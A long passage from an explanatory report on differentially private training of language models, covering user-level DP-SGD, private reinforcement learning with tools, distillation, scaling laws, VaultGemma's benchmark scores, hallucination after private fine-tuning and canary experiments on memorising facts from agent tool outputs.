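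The team measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| ε per sender | Group accounting | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Perplexity was roughly 19 without privacy, so making training private raised it far more than the choice between the two routes did.

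Chua and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that user-wise DP-SGD is generally better. In another of their comparisons, group accounting with each sender's ten longest emails reached 28.23 at ε = 8, which beats both figures in the last row. On a second dataset, of book summaries with the book as the unit, group accounting was very slightly ahead at ε = 8, with 27.00 against 27.02.

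The number of records per user, k, has a clearer effect. With group accounting and random selection, raising k from 2 to 10 without any noise improved perplexity from 23.00 to 19.53. A tight cap therefore worsens perplexity even without noise, because it discards so much text. At ε = 8, k = 10 was still the best of the values tried, but at ε = 1, k = 5 did best because the extra noise needed to hide ten emails outweighed the benefit of more varied data.

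A larger k does not raise the noise multiplier in user-wise DP-SGD, because the program averages the k gradients before clipping them. Chua and colleagues describe the benefit of a larger k as consistent, with diminishing returns, but their results on email are mixed. On that data, k = 10 was best at ε = 1 and ε = 8 but no better than k = 2 at ε = 3, and k = 5 was worse than k = 2 whenever they added noise. The variation between settings is about as large as some of the effects they discuss.

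They also compared ways to choose the records. Picking the longest emails worked best for group accounting. For user-wise DP-SGD, the best method joined all of a sender's emails into one document and took random chunks of it, which gives the model more varied text during training. An agent developer might hesitate to do the same with trajectories, because a random chunk may contain an answer without the tool output it was based on.

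Group accounting is easier to add to an existing private training pipeline, because it mainly needs a filter on the dataset and a different accountant. User-wise DP-SGD needs a data loader that can fetch records by user. Neither takes much extra computing time. On three sizes of GPT-2, each made training steps between 4% and 9% longer than in non-private training.

Unlike records in the textbook case, forwarded emails contain other people's messages, which complicates the privacy accounting. The team therefore removed them during data preparation. Tool outputs cause the same problem in agent logs, but the affected records are much harder to delete, so the user may not be the right unit to protect.

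### Why the theoretically optimal method did not help

Chua and colleagues also examined an algorithm by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu that has the best known error rate in theory. Its starting point is that user-wise DP-SGD adds enough noise for the worst case, in which one user's average gradient has the maximum length C and points away from everyone else's. If the users' gradients are close together, removing one user can barely change their average.

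The algorithm first tests privately whether most of the gradients lie within a distance τ of one another. If they do, it drops the outliers and adds noise proportional to τ instead of C. Otherwise, it stops without producing a useful model. The optimality proof assumes that every record comes independently from the same distribution, so that all users' averages approach a common value as each user contributes more records.

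With ε = 3, the algorithm needed less noise than ordinary user-wise DP-SGD in most settings only if τ was below a tenth of C. In the emails and book summaries, τ was about equal to C. Part of the reason is that the experiments used at most 50 records per user, and averaging 50 independent records shrinks random variation only about sevenfold. Users also differ in ways that averaging can't remove. The wholesaler's accountants and warehouse managers ask their agent for different things, so their average gradients would differ even with thousands of trajectories each.

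### Larger tests with a fixed amount of computation

Charles and colleagues ran the same comparison at a much larger scale, using a model with 350 million weights. Their main dataset had about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. Their other dataset, CC-News, had 708,241 news articles from 8,759 web domains, and they counted each domain as a user. They removed text that overlapped with these datasets from the model's pre-training data, so that the model could learn something new from private fine-tuning.

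They gave both routes the same number of gradient computations per step: 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384. This makes the comparison fairer, because a user-wise step with k records per user computes k gradients for each user. On Stack Overflow, user-wise DP-SGD did at least as well as group accounting in every setting, with the largest advantage at small ε and with more computation. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all. Both routes always did better than the model without fine-tuning.

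*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a later post, describes the CC-News exceptions differently. It lists stricter privacy among the cases where user-wise DP-SGD lost, whereas the 2024 paper reports that the method did especially well under stricter privacy. The post accompanies a later version of the paper, which may explain the discrepancy. In both accounts, user-wise DP-SGD needs plenty of computation to show its advantage.

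The CC-News models do not have the stated ε for the 8,759 domains that served as users, which matters for a company with 5,000 users. Because the dataset had so few users, Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many. When they varied only this assumed number, group accounting gained more from extra users and user-wise DP-SGD gained more from extra computation. Both this team and Chua's also shuffled their data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, so their figures are better suited to comparing methods than to certifying a model.

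The rules for choosing k may be the more lasting contribution, since testing many values on private data is expensive and uses up privacy budget. For group accounting, setting k to the median number of records per user, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News, worked well across levels of ε and computation. The median depends on private data, so a company would also have to estimate it with a private method.

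In user-wise DP-SGD, a developer who can compute only a fixed number of gradients has to choose between including more users and using more records from each user. Charles and colleagues start with few users and few records per user. They estimate whether doubling the users or doubling the records per user would reduce the noise more, make the better change, and repeat until they reach the computation limit. Doubling the users lowers the noise in the average even though σ rises, while doubling the records per user lowers the typical length of a user's average gradient. They estimate that length by using the untrained model to compute gradients for a sample of users.

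On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was best to take one example from each user until a step included 512 users, and then to take more examples per user. Even with the largest budgets, the best setting had at least ten times as many users as examples per user. Earlier work had used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users, which suits training on phones, where communication is the bottleneck. In a data centre, 64 examples from each of 4,096 users gave a lower loss for about the same computation.

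*DP-LAC* (2026) adjusts C automatically during federated fine-tuning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals compute updates on their own data and send them to a server. The method adds no further settings to tune, which is useful for anyone who cannot do many trial runs. With 1,000 clients, and with the privacy loss from tuning included, it outperformed other adaptive methods by 6.6% on average. However, the Stack Overflow experiment had far more clients.

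### All attempts at one task

In reinforcement learning, the training data may consist only of tasks, and the model produces the rest during training. Zhao and colleagues worked out a private version of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes G attempts at the same prompt. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO then scores the attempts against each other:

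A_g = (r_g − μ) / (s + c)

Here r_g is the reward for attempt g, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for this prompt, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Each attempt's score depends on the rewards of the other attempts. If two out of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. If a third were also right, the scores would be about 1.21 and −0.72. Changing one reward alters the gradients of all eight attempts, so they can't usefully be treated as independent records.

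Removing a prompt from the dataset also removes every attempt at it. If each attempt's gradient were clipped separately, hiding a prompt with eight attempts would take eight times as much noise as hiding a single attempt. DP-GRPO, the private version of GRPO, therefore clips the attempts' joint gradient once. This limits the prompt's influence to C instead of GC, where C is the clipping threshold and G is the number of attempts.

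This works only if the training software scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. Some software instead normalises rewards across the whole batch. Removing one prompt would then change the scores, and hence the gradients, of all the others, so clipping each prompt's gradient would no longer limit that prompt's influence.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using rank-4 LoRA and eight attempts per prompt. They had about 7,000 training prompts for each of three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). Each step drew 128 prompts on average, and training lasted 50 or 100 steps. The privacy guarantee of ε = 8 covered the presence of one prompt together with its reference answer.

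Their control went through the same private training but with all scores set to zero, so it had no signal about which attempts were right. The gain over this control measures what the model learned from rewards, excluding any effect of clipping and noise alone.

| | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 49.1% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| Private training without reward signal | 48.9% | 71.1% | 67.2% |
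| Private training with reward signal | 51.6% | 74.3% | 71.5% |
| Gain over the control, in points | 2.65 | 3.24 | 4.26 |
| Share of the non-private gain kept | 85% | 90% | 45% |

The CommonsenseQA figures use a lenient scorer that accepts the last answer a model clearly states. The gains are real but small, and about half of the MATH gain comes from formatting. The standard MATH scorer accepts only answers in a marked box. Accepting complete answers outside the box as well reduced the gain over the control from 2.65 to 1.34 points. Private training made almost no difference on problems that the original model already answered in the required format. GSM8K's scorer accepts unboxed answers, so the gain there is better evidence that the model got more answers right.

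The shares in the last row measure gains over the untrained model. Those for the two mathematics benchmarks are rough because they compare the private runs with a single non-private run that used different settings, and because the non-private gains were only 2.96 and 4.02 points. On CommonsenseQA, non-private training gained 10.52 points, and private training kept less than half of that gain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that noise shortens each useful step, and that this matters more when there is more to learn. Good retention on a task with little room for improvement is therefore weak evidence of how private training would perform on an unfamiliar company workflow.

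The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more worrying for companies that want to train on logs. At the same ε, the team also trained models to imitate either the reference solutions or the original model's correct attempts. Neither measurably improved accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks, where DP-GRPO scored 2.3 to 3.8 points higher. On CommonsenseQA, imitating a reference answer of only four tokens worked as well as DP-GRPO.

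The researchers attribute this to the limit on how much gradient each record can contribute. With a four-token target, all of that gradient goes toward the answer, while with a worked solution it is spread over every step of the derivation. A trajectory with many tool calls is also a long target. This explanation still needs a direct test, and the supervised runs used settings chosen from a small pilot, so the result does not show that private imitation of long texts must fail.

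### Attempts that call tools

The three benchmarks are single-turn tasks, in which the model reads a question and writes an answer without using tools or receiving new information. An agent may make several tool calls in one attempt at a task, reading each output before it continues.

The privacy proof still applies in principle. Zhao and colleagues show that it holds for any way of computing a record's gradient that depends only on that record, the current weights and fresh randomness. The program could therefore run eight attempts with ten tool calls each, mask the tool outputs in the loss, add up all the gradients and clip the total once. The 80 calls would not change ε, but they would slow training and have to share a single clipped gradient.

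Tools can easily break the condition that a gradient depends only on its own record. Suppose the agent saves notes in a shared folder while working on one employee's task, and a later attempt at another employee's task finds them. Removing the first task would then also change the second task's gradient. A developer can prevent this by giving every task its own fresh copy of the files and databases.

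Timing can create similar links. In the DP-GRPO experiments, the answer checker had a ten-second limit, so a heavy load from other prompts could in theory change a reward. The researchers disclosed this gap but did not measure its effect. Agents wait for search engines and databases far more often than for one final check, so one task would have many more chances to slow down another.

Tools that return other people's data are harder to deal with, and their effect depends on what the guarantee is meant to hide. Suppose the wholesaler trains on tasks, and its order database stays the same whichever tasks are in the training set. Removing one task then changes only that task's gradient, so the guarantee for the task is valid. But it does not protect the customer whose address the database returns, because twenty different tasks could all retrieve that address.

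A guarantee for the customer would have to compare training with and without all of her data, including her entries in the database. Deleting those entries can change the tool outputs in every task that looks her up, and so can change twenty clipped gradients at once. The developer would have to account for the largest number of tasks that any one customer's data can affect, or restrict each task's tools to data from the same protected unit. The second option is simple for a personal assistant that searches only its owner's mailbox, but it would make the wholesaler's agent useless because its job is to look up customers.

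Reinforcement learning also adds data that was never in the log. The model makes new attempts in every round, and its searches may find documents that none of the original trajectories contained. A company that checked its logs carefully before training would still have to control what the tools can return during training.

If all eight attempts at one order find the Leeds memo, task-level clipping limits their joint influence to C. Other tasks that lead to the memo still add their own gradients.

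### Learning from a teacher model

Companies often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called *distillation*, because the small model is cheaper to run. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi et al., 2026) combines distillation with DP-SGD. The small model, the student, reads a prompt from the private data and writes a continuation. The larger model, the teacher, then gives its probabilities for each token at each point in that continuation, and the student trains to match them. This corrects the student's own mistakes, which is helpful because the noise in private training causes more of them. In the main configuration, half of the steps use the original text from the private record instead of the student's continuation.

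The student had 82 million weights and the teacher 774 million. At ε = 2 for each record, the student reached a perplexity of 41.68 on Yelp reviews, compared with 48.12 for private fine-tuning without a teacher. On patent abstracts the figures were 30.63 and 41.80. The figures for fine-tuning without a teacher come from an earlier paper, not new runs. Khadem and colleagues also set δ to one divided by the number of records, a value Dwork and Roth advise against.

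The guarantee covers only the effect of the student's private training data on the student's updates. It assumes that the teacher is public or was trained on other data. This assumption would fail if the wholesaler had already fine-tuned the teacher on the same logs without privacy. The teacher might have memorised the customer's address and give it a high probability whenever her name appears, and the student could then learn the address from many different prompts. DP-SGD would clip the gradient from each of those prompts, but removing the customer's trajectory from the student's data would not remove what the teacher had learned from it.

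The wholesaler could use a teacher that has never seen the logs. It could also train the teacher privately, as long as it includes the teacher's privacy loss in the student's total. If the teacher and the student are each trained on the logs with ε = 2 per trajectory, adding the two gives ε = 4, even if the company never releases the teacher. A privately trained teacher could still learn the Leeds closing date from the 400 trajectories that contain it and pass it on to the student.

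## What private training costs in accuracy, facts and compute

Private training takes more computation than ordinary training and produces a less accurate model. Knowledge of particular facts declines more than general language skill. How much a model loses depends largely on the *noise-to-batch ratio*, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient. With a clipping norm of 1, this is σ divided by the expected batch size.

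### Why large batches help, and where the benefit stops

In DP-SGD, many steps with a small batch work less well than fewer steps with a larger one. The program adds noise once per step, whatever the batch size, so a larger batch spreads that noise over more records. In ordinary training, the two approaches work about equally well, up to a limit.

The table gives a rough calculation of the effect for the wholesaler's 100,000 trajectories. Only the batch size changes, and the other settings stay at 673 steps, ε = 2 and δ = 9 × 10⁻⁷, as before.

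| Trajectories per step | σ | Noise-to-batch ratio | Computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 3,000 | About 1.9 | 0.00065 | 3 |
| 20,000 | About 12 | 0.0006 | 20 |
| 100,000 (the whole log) | About 58 | 0.0006 | 100 |

Tripling the batch size from 1,000 lowers the ratio by about a third, but larger batches bring almost no further gain. At low sampling rates σ rises much more slowly than the batch size, but at high rates it rises in proportion, so the ratio stops falling. At this ε and number of steps, the wholesaler can't get the ratio below about 0.0006, however many processors it rents. With ten times as many trajectories, it could reach a tenth of that.

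*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in general terms. Doubling ε, the batch size or the number of records alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing compute together with either ε or the amount of data keeps lowering the ratio.

### Dividing a compute budget

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and training length. McKenna and colleagues fitted one for private training. They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise.

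All their runs used batches of 1,024 records. They assumed that ε and the batch size affect the loss mainly through the noise-to-batch ratio, and used a privacy accountant to calculate which ratio any other batch size would give. Their results for very large batches are therefore predictions. They estimate the computation for a run as

6 · M · B · S · T

arithmetic operations, where M is the number of weights, B the batch size in sequences, S the sequence length in tokens and T the number of steps. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants larger batches has to accept a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer steps.

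Differential privacy greatly changes the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, while ordinary scaling laws recommend about 10 billion. By the formula above, the smaller model would train on about 17 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 170 billion.

Developers often train ordinary models on about 20 tokens per weight, but McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight for ε between 1 and 10. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the data, the best ratio behaves more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without noise.

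They also compared three ways to spend 10¹⁹ operations on a dataset of 10 million records:

| Weights | Sequences per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 |
| 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 |
| 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 |

The first configuration is close to what an ordinary scaling law would recommend, but it performed very badly at most values of ε. An expert in private training might choose the last one for its huge batches. None of the three was best at every ε, so developers who use the same configuration for every ε, as many papers do, overstate how much privacy reduces performance at some settings. A configuration chosen with the private scaling law matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

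With 100 million records and ε = 1, the predicted loss stops improving with more computation at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. To train a model with a billion weights efficiently, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, a loose ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. They leave fine-tuning to future work. The accounting behind the noise-to-batch ratio also applies to fine-tuning, but these model sizes don't, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the language.

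### VaultGemma's scores

VaultGemma, the Google model from earlier sections, is a large test of these predictions. When Google released it in September 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna used an extended version of the scaling law to choose its configuration, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

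Training ran on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and added up the results of 64 rounds before each update to the model's weights. This gave an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With σ at about 0.61, the noise-to-batch ratio was about 0.0000012, some 500 times lower than the wholesaler's floor.

Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through its 13 trillion tokens of data. This is roughly 53,000 tokens per weight. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights.

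Sinha and McKenna compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of about the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations, multiple choice) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
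| TriviaQA (general knowledge, open answers) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

According to the VaultGemma paper, private training now gives about the performance that ordinary training gave five years earlier. VaultGemma's score is 73% of that of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinarily trained model, on ARC-Easy but only 28% on TriviaQA. Part of this difference comes from the test format, because guessing earns about 25% on a question with four options and almost nothing on an open question. Gemma 3 1B was also trained on a different mixture of data. Even so, the size of the loss on TriviaQA suggests that private training especially harms the recall of particular facts.

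### False statements after private fine-tuning

The strongest evidence about facts in fine-tuning comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model whose original training data is public and ends in 2020, so they could choose Wikipedia articles that could not have been in that data.

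They collected 124 articles about AI, mostly on products and models that did not exist before 2020, and 231 science articles written after the cutoff. They mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles and used LoRA to train the model to write an article from its title. They included several AI articles that mention the same subjects, such as the company DeepSeek and its chatbot, so that a private model had a chance to learn about those subjects from more than one record.

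The team measured accuracy with *FactScore*. A language model breaks each generated article into short claims and checks every claim against the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
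| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning kept less than a fifth of that gain at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the model scored below its starting point. Ramesh and colleagues say that the drop below the starting point could be due to chance. The gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning is more reliable. It was statistically significant in every comparison except the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles that compared topics instead of individual responses.

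Five graduate students in computer science also checked claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among articles with higher FactScores, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether the source supported a claim, so the ranking of the FactScores is more reliable than their exact values.

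Besides adding noise, the private runs used batches of 4,096 instead of the ordinary run's 8, trained for 20 passes instead of 15, and gave the LoRA matrices more weight, all to help the model learn despite the noise. The paper describes the protected unit inconsistently, as a 512-token sequence in some places and a whole document in another.

Private fine-tuning reduced GPT-J's performance on new material but not on its original training data. On 250 articles from that data, the model scored 29.7 before fine-tuning, 29.5 at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8.

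Private pre-training lowered scores more. VaultGemma scored 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 50.3 for the non-private Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1, although its training ended before the articles were written.

### Why lower perplexity can hide the problem

Ramesh and colleagues found that articles from the private model contained more false claims than those from the ordinary model, but often had lower average perplexity. Perplexity can therefore miss factual errors, though researchers often use it to judge private training, as in the experiments on emails and patent abstracts in the previous section.

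They appear to have measured the perplexity of the generated articles. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so an invented release date can score as well as a real one.

Perplexity on real text has a similar weakness, because it averages over every token and most tokens carry no specific fact. For a ten-token sentence that ends with the month of an event, one model might give each of the first nine tokens a probability of 50% and the correct month 60%, for a perplexity of 1.96. Another might give the first nine tokens 60% each and the correct month only 15%. The second model has a better (lower) perplexity, 1.91, but is only a quarter as likely to name the right month.

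### How noise flattens the model's predictions

The privately trained models filled gaps in their knowledge with invented details when they could have written shorter or vaguer articles, so learning less doesn't fully explain their false claims. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent from Google DeepMind, they described a video game. The same inventions recurred across several attempts at an article, so the errors came partly from the model itself, not only from random choices during writing.

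Ramesh and colleagues trace this partly to flatter predictions. At each position in a text, they counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the model's probability. The number grew as ε shrank, which means the private models spread their probability over more alternatives.

A much simpler model shows how noise can produce false statements. The team made up 2,000 statements to treat as true, each combining a person, a food and a place, and drew 200 training examples from them. Their model only counted which word followed which. They then added random noise to every count and set negative results to zero. Word pairs that never occurred in the training examples could then have positive counts, so the model began to produce them. The share of false statements rose with the noise.

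Adding noise to word counts is only an analogy for DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients, but it helps explain why flattening harmed new facts and not old ones. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, also flattens its predictions but keeps the same token most likely. Noise from private training can change the order. Flattening does little harm while the correct token remains the most likely, but it produces a false statement when a wrong token overtakes the correct one. On GPT-J's original training data, the private and ordinary models mostly agreed on which tokens were likely, with an average overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the new articles, the overlap fell to 0.62.

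### Training fewer weights or directions

Adding noise to fewer coordinates can reduce the damage. With a noise-to-batch ratio of 0.001, the noise across the 262,144 LoRA weights of the earlier matrix has a total length of about 0.5, half the maximum length of the average gradient. Across 32 coordinates, its length would be only about 0.006.

*Subspace fine-tuning* attempts this kind of reduction. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model briefly and record how its weights move. They then find the 32 or 64 directions that account for most of the movement. In the main training run, they reduce each record's gradient to its components along those directions, clip it, add noise and convert the result back into an update for all the weights.

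They tested the method on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using tasks that involve sorting text into two or three categories. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4 on two of these tasks, QNLI and MNLI. In QNLI, the model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Method | QNLI | MNLI |
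|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Private LoRA | 80.5% | 43.3% |
| Subspace method, main result | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Subspace method, directions also found privately | 65.7% | 35.8% |

The main scores appear to show almost no loss of accuracy, but they seem to depend on directions found without noise. In the last row, where the method had to find its directions privately within the same total ε, accuracy on MNLI fell nearly to the level of guessing. If the noiseless directions came from the private data itself, the complete procedure does not satisfy ε = 4.

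Directions from related public data would avoid this problem. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two sets of film reviews. With directions from one set, private training on the other reached 90% to 91% accuracy, a few points below the main result. However, the two sets are very similar, and a company may not have public trajectories that resemble its own.

The comparison methods were also weak. All methods used batches of 32 records, a poor choice for private training. Sha and colleagues reached 71.2% on MNLI with private LoRA on the same base model at ε = 5, far above the 43.3% in the table, although their set-up differed in other ways.

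Their own method, *selective fine-tuning*, trains only some of the model's layers. It uses a small part of the privacy budget, usually ε = 0.3, to create an artificial dataset that resembles the private one. It then tests different sets of layers on the artificial data, under the most harmful disturbance about as large as the expected noise. The layers that still perform well are then trained privately with the remaining budget. Because the choice of layers uses only the artificial data, the reported ε covers the whole procedure.

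The gains are modest. At ε = 5, average accuracy over four classification tasks rose from 65.0% to 67.3% for OPT-350M, a model with 350 million weights. For the larger RoBERTa model at ε = 1, it rose from 73.5% to 74.5%. Sha and colleagues show mathematically that the potential damage from noise in one step grows with the number of trained weights, but training fewer weights discards some of the useful gradient. Their best results came from training about 15 layers. LoRA, which trains very few weights, scored 58.4% on OPT-350M at ε = 5, compared with 65.0% for full fine-tuning.

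These methods have so far improved classification, where the model only has to choose the right label. Neither experiment tested whether they preserve facts in longer answers. Ramesh and colleagues tested a related method, which varies the amount of noise between weights, and found that it did not reduce false claims.

### Training time and larger models

Private training takes more computation because each gradient can take longer, since the program has to clip every record's gradient separately, and because the large batches require more gradients in total. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) cites increases in training time of up to 20 times. Chua and colleagues found a far smaller overhead on GPT-2, so the clipping method and the hardware probably matter a great deal.

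With LoRA, private training can be practical for fairly large models. Each private run on the 6-billion-weight GPT-J took about 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Ramesh and colleagues did not attempt full fine-tuning because storing a separate gradient for each example would have taken more memory than most academic laboratories have.

Das and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, DP-SGD and LoRA without added noise on models including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion weights. Their data included simulated customer-service conversations with names, telephone numbers and order numbers. They measured privacy by how badly a model predicted the sensitive tokens in its training data, and usefulness by how well it predicted the other tokens in new text.

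By these measures, LoRA protected privacy almost as well as DP-SGD while using much less compute. The result is useful evidence about how much a typical model memorises, but it does not guarantee privacy, because an average over many sensitive tokens can look good even if the model still outputs one customer's telephone number. The measure of usefulness has the same weakness as perplexity, because ordinary words greatly outnumber the tokens that determine whether an answer is true.

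### What this suggests for agent logs

None of these experiments used agent logs, so any conclusion about agent logs is an inference. Agent logs have fewer protected units than the datasets above, and each unit can be very long.

The small number of units probably matters most. The wholesaler has 100,000 trajectories, while VaultGemma's dataset has about 13 billion sequences. Fine-tuning can tolerate more noise than pre-training because it changes the model less, but extra computation cannot reduce the noise below a minimum set by the size of the log. Collecting trajectories for longer would probably help more than buying more processors. If the unit is a user, the wholesaler has only 5,000 units and the minimum noise is higher.

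Large batches of long trajectories take a lot of compute. If each trajectory has 30,000 tokens, a step with 1,000 trajectories processes 30 million tokens, and 673 steps process about 20 billion. Tripling the batch size would raise the total to about 60 billion tokens and lower the noise by only a third. Shorter sequences reduced the compute needed to train VaultGemma, but in agent logs they would separate many answers from the tool outputs they are based on.

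Private training would probably preserve habits that appear in thousands of trajectories, such as using the right format for a database query or checking stock before choosing a warehouse. The added noise would mostly prevent the model from learning details that appear in only a few trajectories. For an agent this is partly an advantage, because it should look up an order's details instead of remembering them.

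Private training may teach the agent the form of an answer without its content. After training on thousands of replies that name a warehouse and a delivery date, the agent may give a plausible warehouse and date even when the order database returns nothing. Validation loss and perplexity could miss this because they average over every token. The wholesaler would need to test the agent with failed searches and missing records, and count how often it invents an answer.

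## When a fact in a tool output becomes knowledge in the weights

Whether a model learns a fact depends heavily on what is in its context when it predicts that fact. The model can copy the closing date from the Leeds memo if the memo is in the context, but when the memo is absent, training strengthens the model's ability to produce the date from its weights. Most of the evidence for this comes from training without differential privacy.

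The gradient shows how large the difference can be. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, so training raises the logit. If the date is a single token, a model that copies well might give it a probability of 98% with the memo in its context, and the gradient would have a magnitude of 0.02. Without the memo, a model that considers every day of the year equally likely would give the date a probability of about 0.3%, and the gradient would be about 50 times as large.

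### Four ways the date can enter the loss

Suppose first that the developer forgets loss masking, so the tool output counts in the loss. The model has to predict the memo from the search query, before the date has appeared in the context. Training therefore rewards recall in each of the 400 trajectories. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting model as inventing page contents and confirmation screens when it should call the tool. The loss still falls smoothly, so the developer gets no warning. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, says that such training rewards memorising the returned rows. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the outputs of a code interpreter for the same reason.

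*Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares training on research-agent trajectories with and without masking the tool responses. Results were mixed without masking and improved with it. The developers credit masking with preventing made-up search results. The comparison measured task performance, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the model absorbs facts from tool responses.

*RING* (2026) deliberately rewards this kind of recall. A model first trains on a collection of documents, then learns to write out the relevant passages from its weights before it answers. Part of its reward depends on how closely the titles and text match the originals. A wholesaler that trained a model on tool outputs would unintentionally be doing a crude version of this.

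The developer normally masks the tool output in the loss, so the memo it contains affects the update only through later tokens, as *ACC* (2026) notes. The answer normally copies the date from the memo, so the gradient mainly trains the model to find the memo in the context and copy the right part. A model that already copies well has little left to learn from the date itself.

An answer can also paraphrase the memo or compute something from it. For example, "Leeds will have been closed for four days" combines the closing date of 30 June with the order's due date of 4 July. For a model that can already do the subtraction, producing this answer is close to copying. A model that can't do it can lower its loss either by learning the rule or by remembering which answer belongs to which request.

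Finally, the memo may be missing from the training text while the answer still states the date. A filter may have removed the memo because it is confidential, the software may have cut off the start of a long run, or the company may have stored a summary of the earlier steps that omits the date. The stripped trajectories that B and colleagues used may have similar gaps, because the next call can depend on a deleted response. In such cases the model can lower its loss only by associating the date with the remaining text, such as the warehouse's name, so it again learns to recall the date.

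*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deliberately withholds text to store knowledge in weights. One copy of a frozen 7-billion-weight model receives passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a second copy does not. An added network of about 1.5 billion weights learns to make up the difference between their predictions. After one pass over English Wikipedia, the average score on five sets of factual questions rose from 32.8% to 34.5% without retrieval. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the ordinary next-token training that the method also includes.

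### The canary experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI compared copying and recall directly. They trained models without differential privacy on data that included *canaries*, which are records containing invented secrets. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B on the Banking77 dataset to sort bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. They added 64 canary messages, each with an invented customer and a four-digit reference code. The target response always included the code, while the message either showed the code or had the word "redacted" in its place.

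At test time they hid the code, so the model could produce it only from memory. They scored the result by *exposure*:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

N is the number of candidate codes, and r is the true code's rank when the model orders the candidates by probability. With 10,000 four-digit codes, a rank of 1 gives 13.29 and a rank in the middle gives 1, so a model would get a median near 1 by chance.

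A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to find buttons and fields in screenshots. In the canaries, the model had to type a longer code of letters and digits that was either visible or blacked out on the screen. The team ranked each true code against 19,999 random ones, so the maximum exposure was 14.29.

| Median exposure with the code hidden at test time | GPT-OSS-20B, bank messages | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screen tasks |
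|---|---|---|
| Code visible during training | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 1.39 after 128 appearances |
| Code redacted during training | 13.29, the maximum, by 16 appearances | 14.29, the maximum, after 4 appearances |

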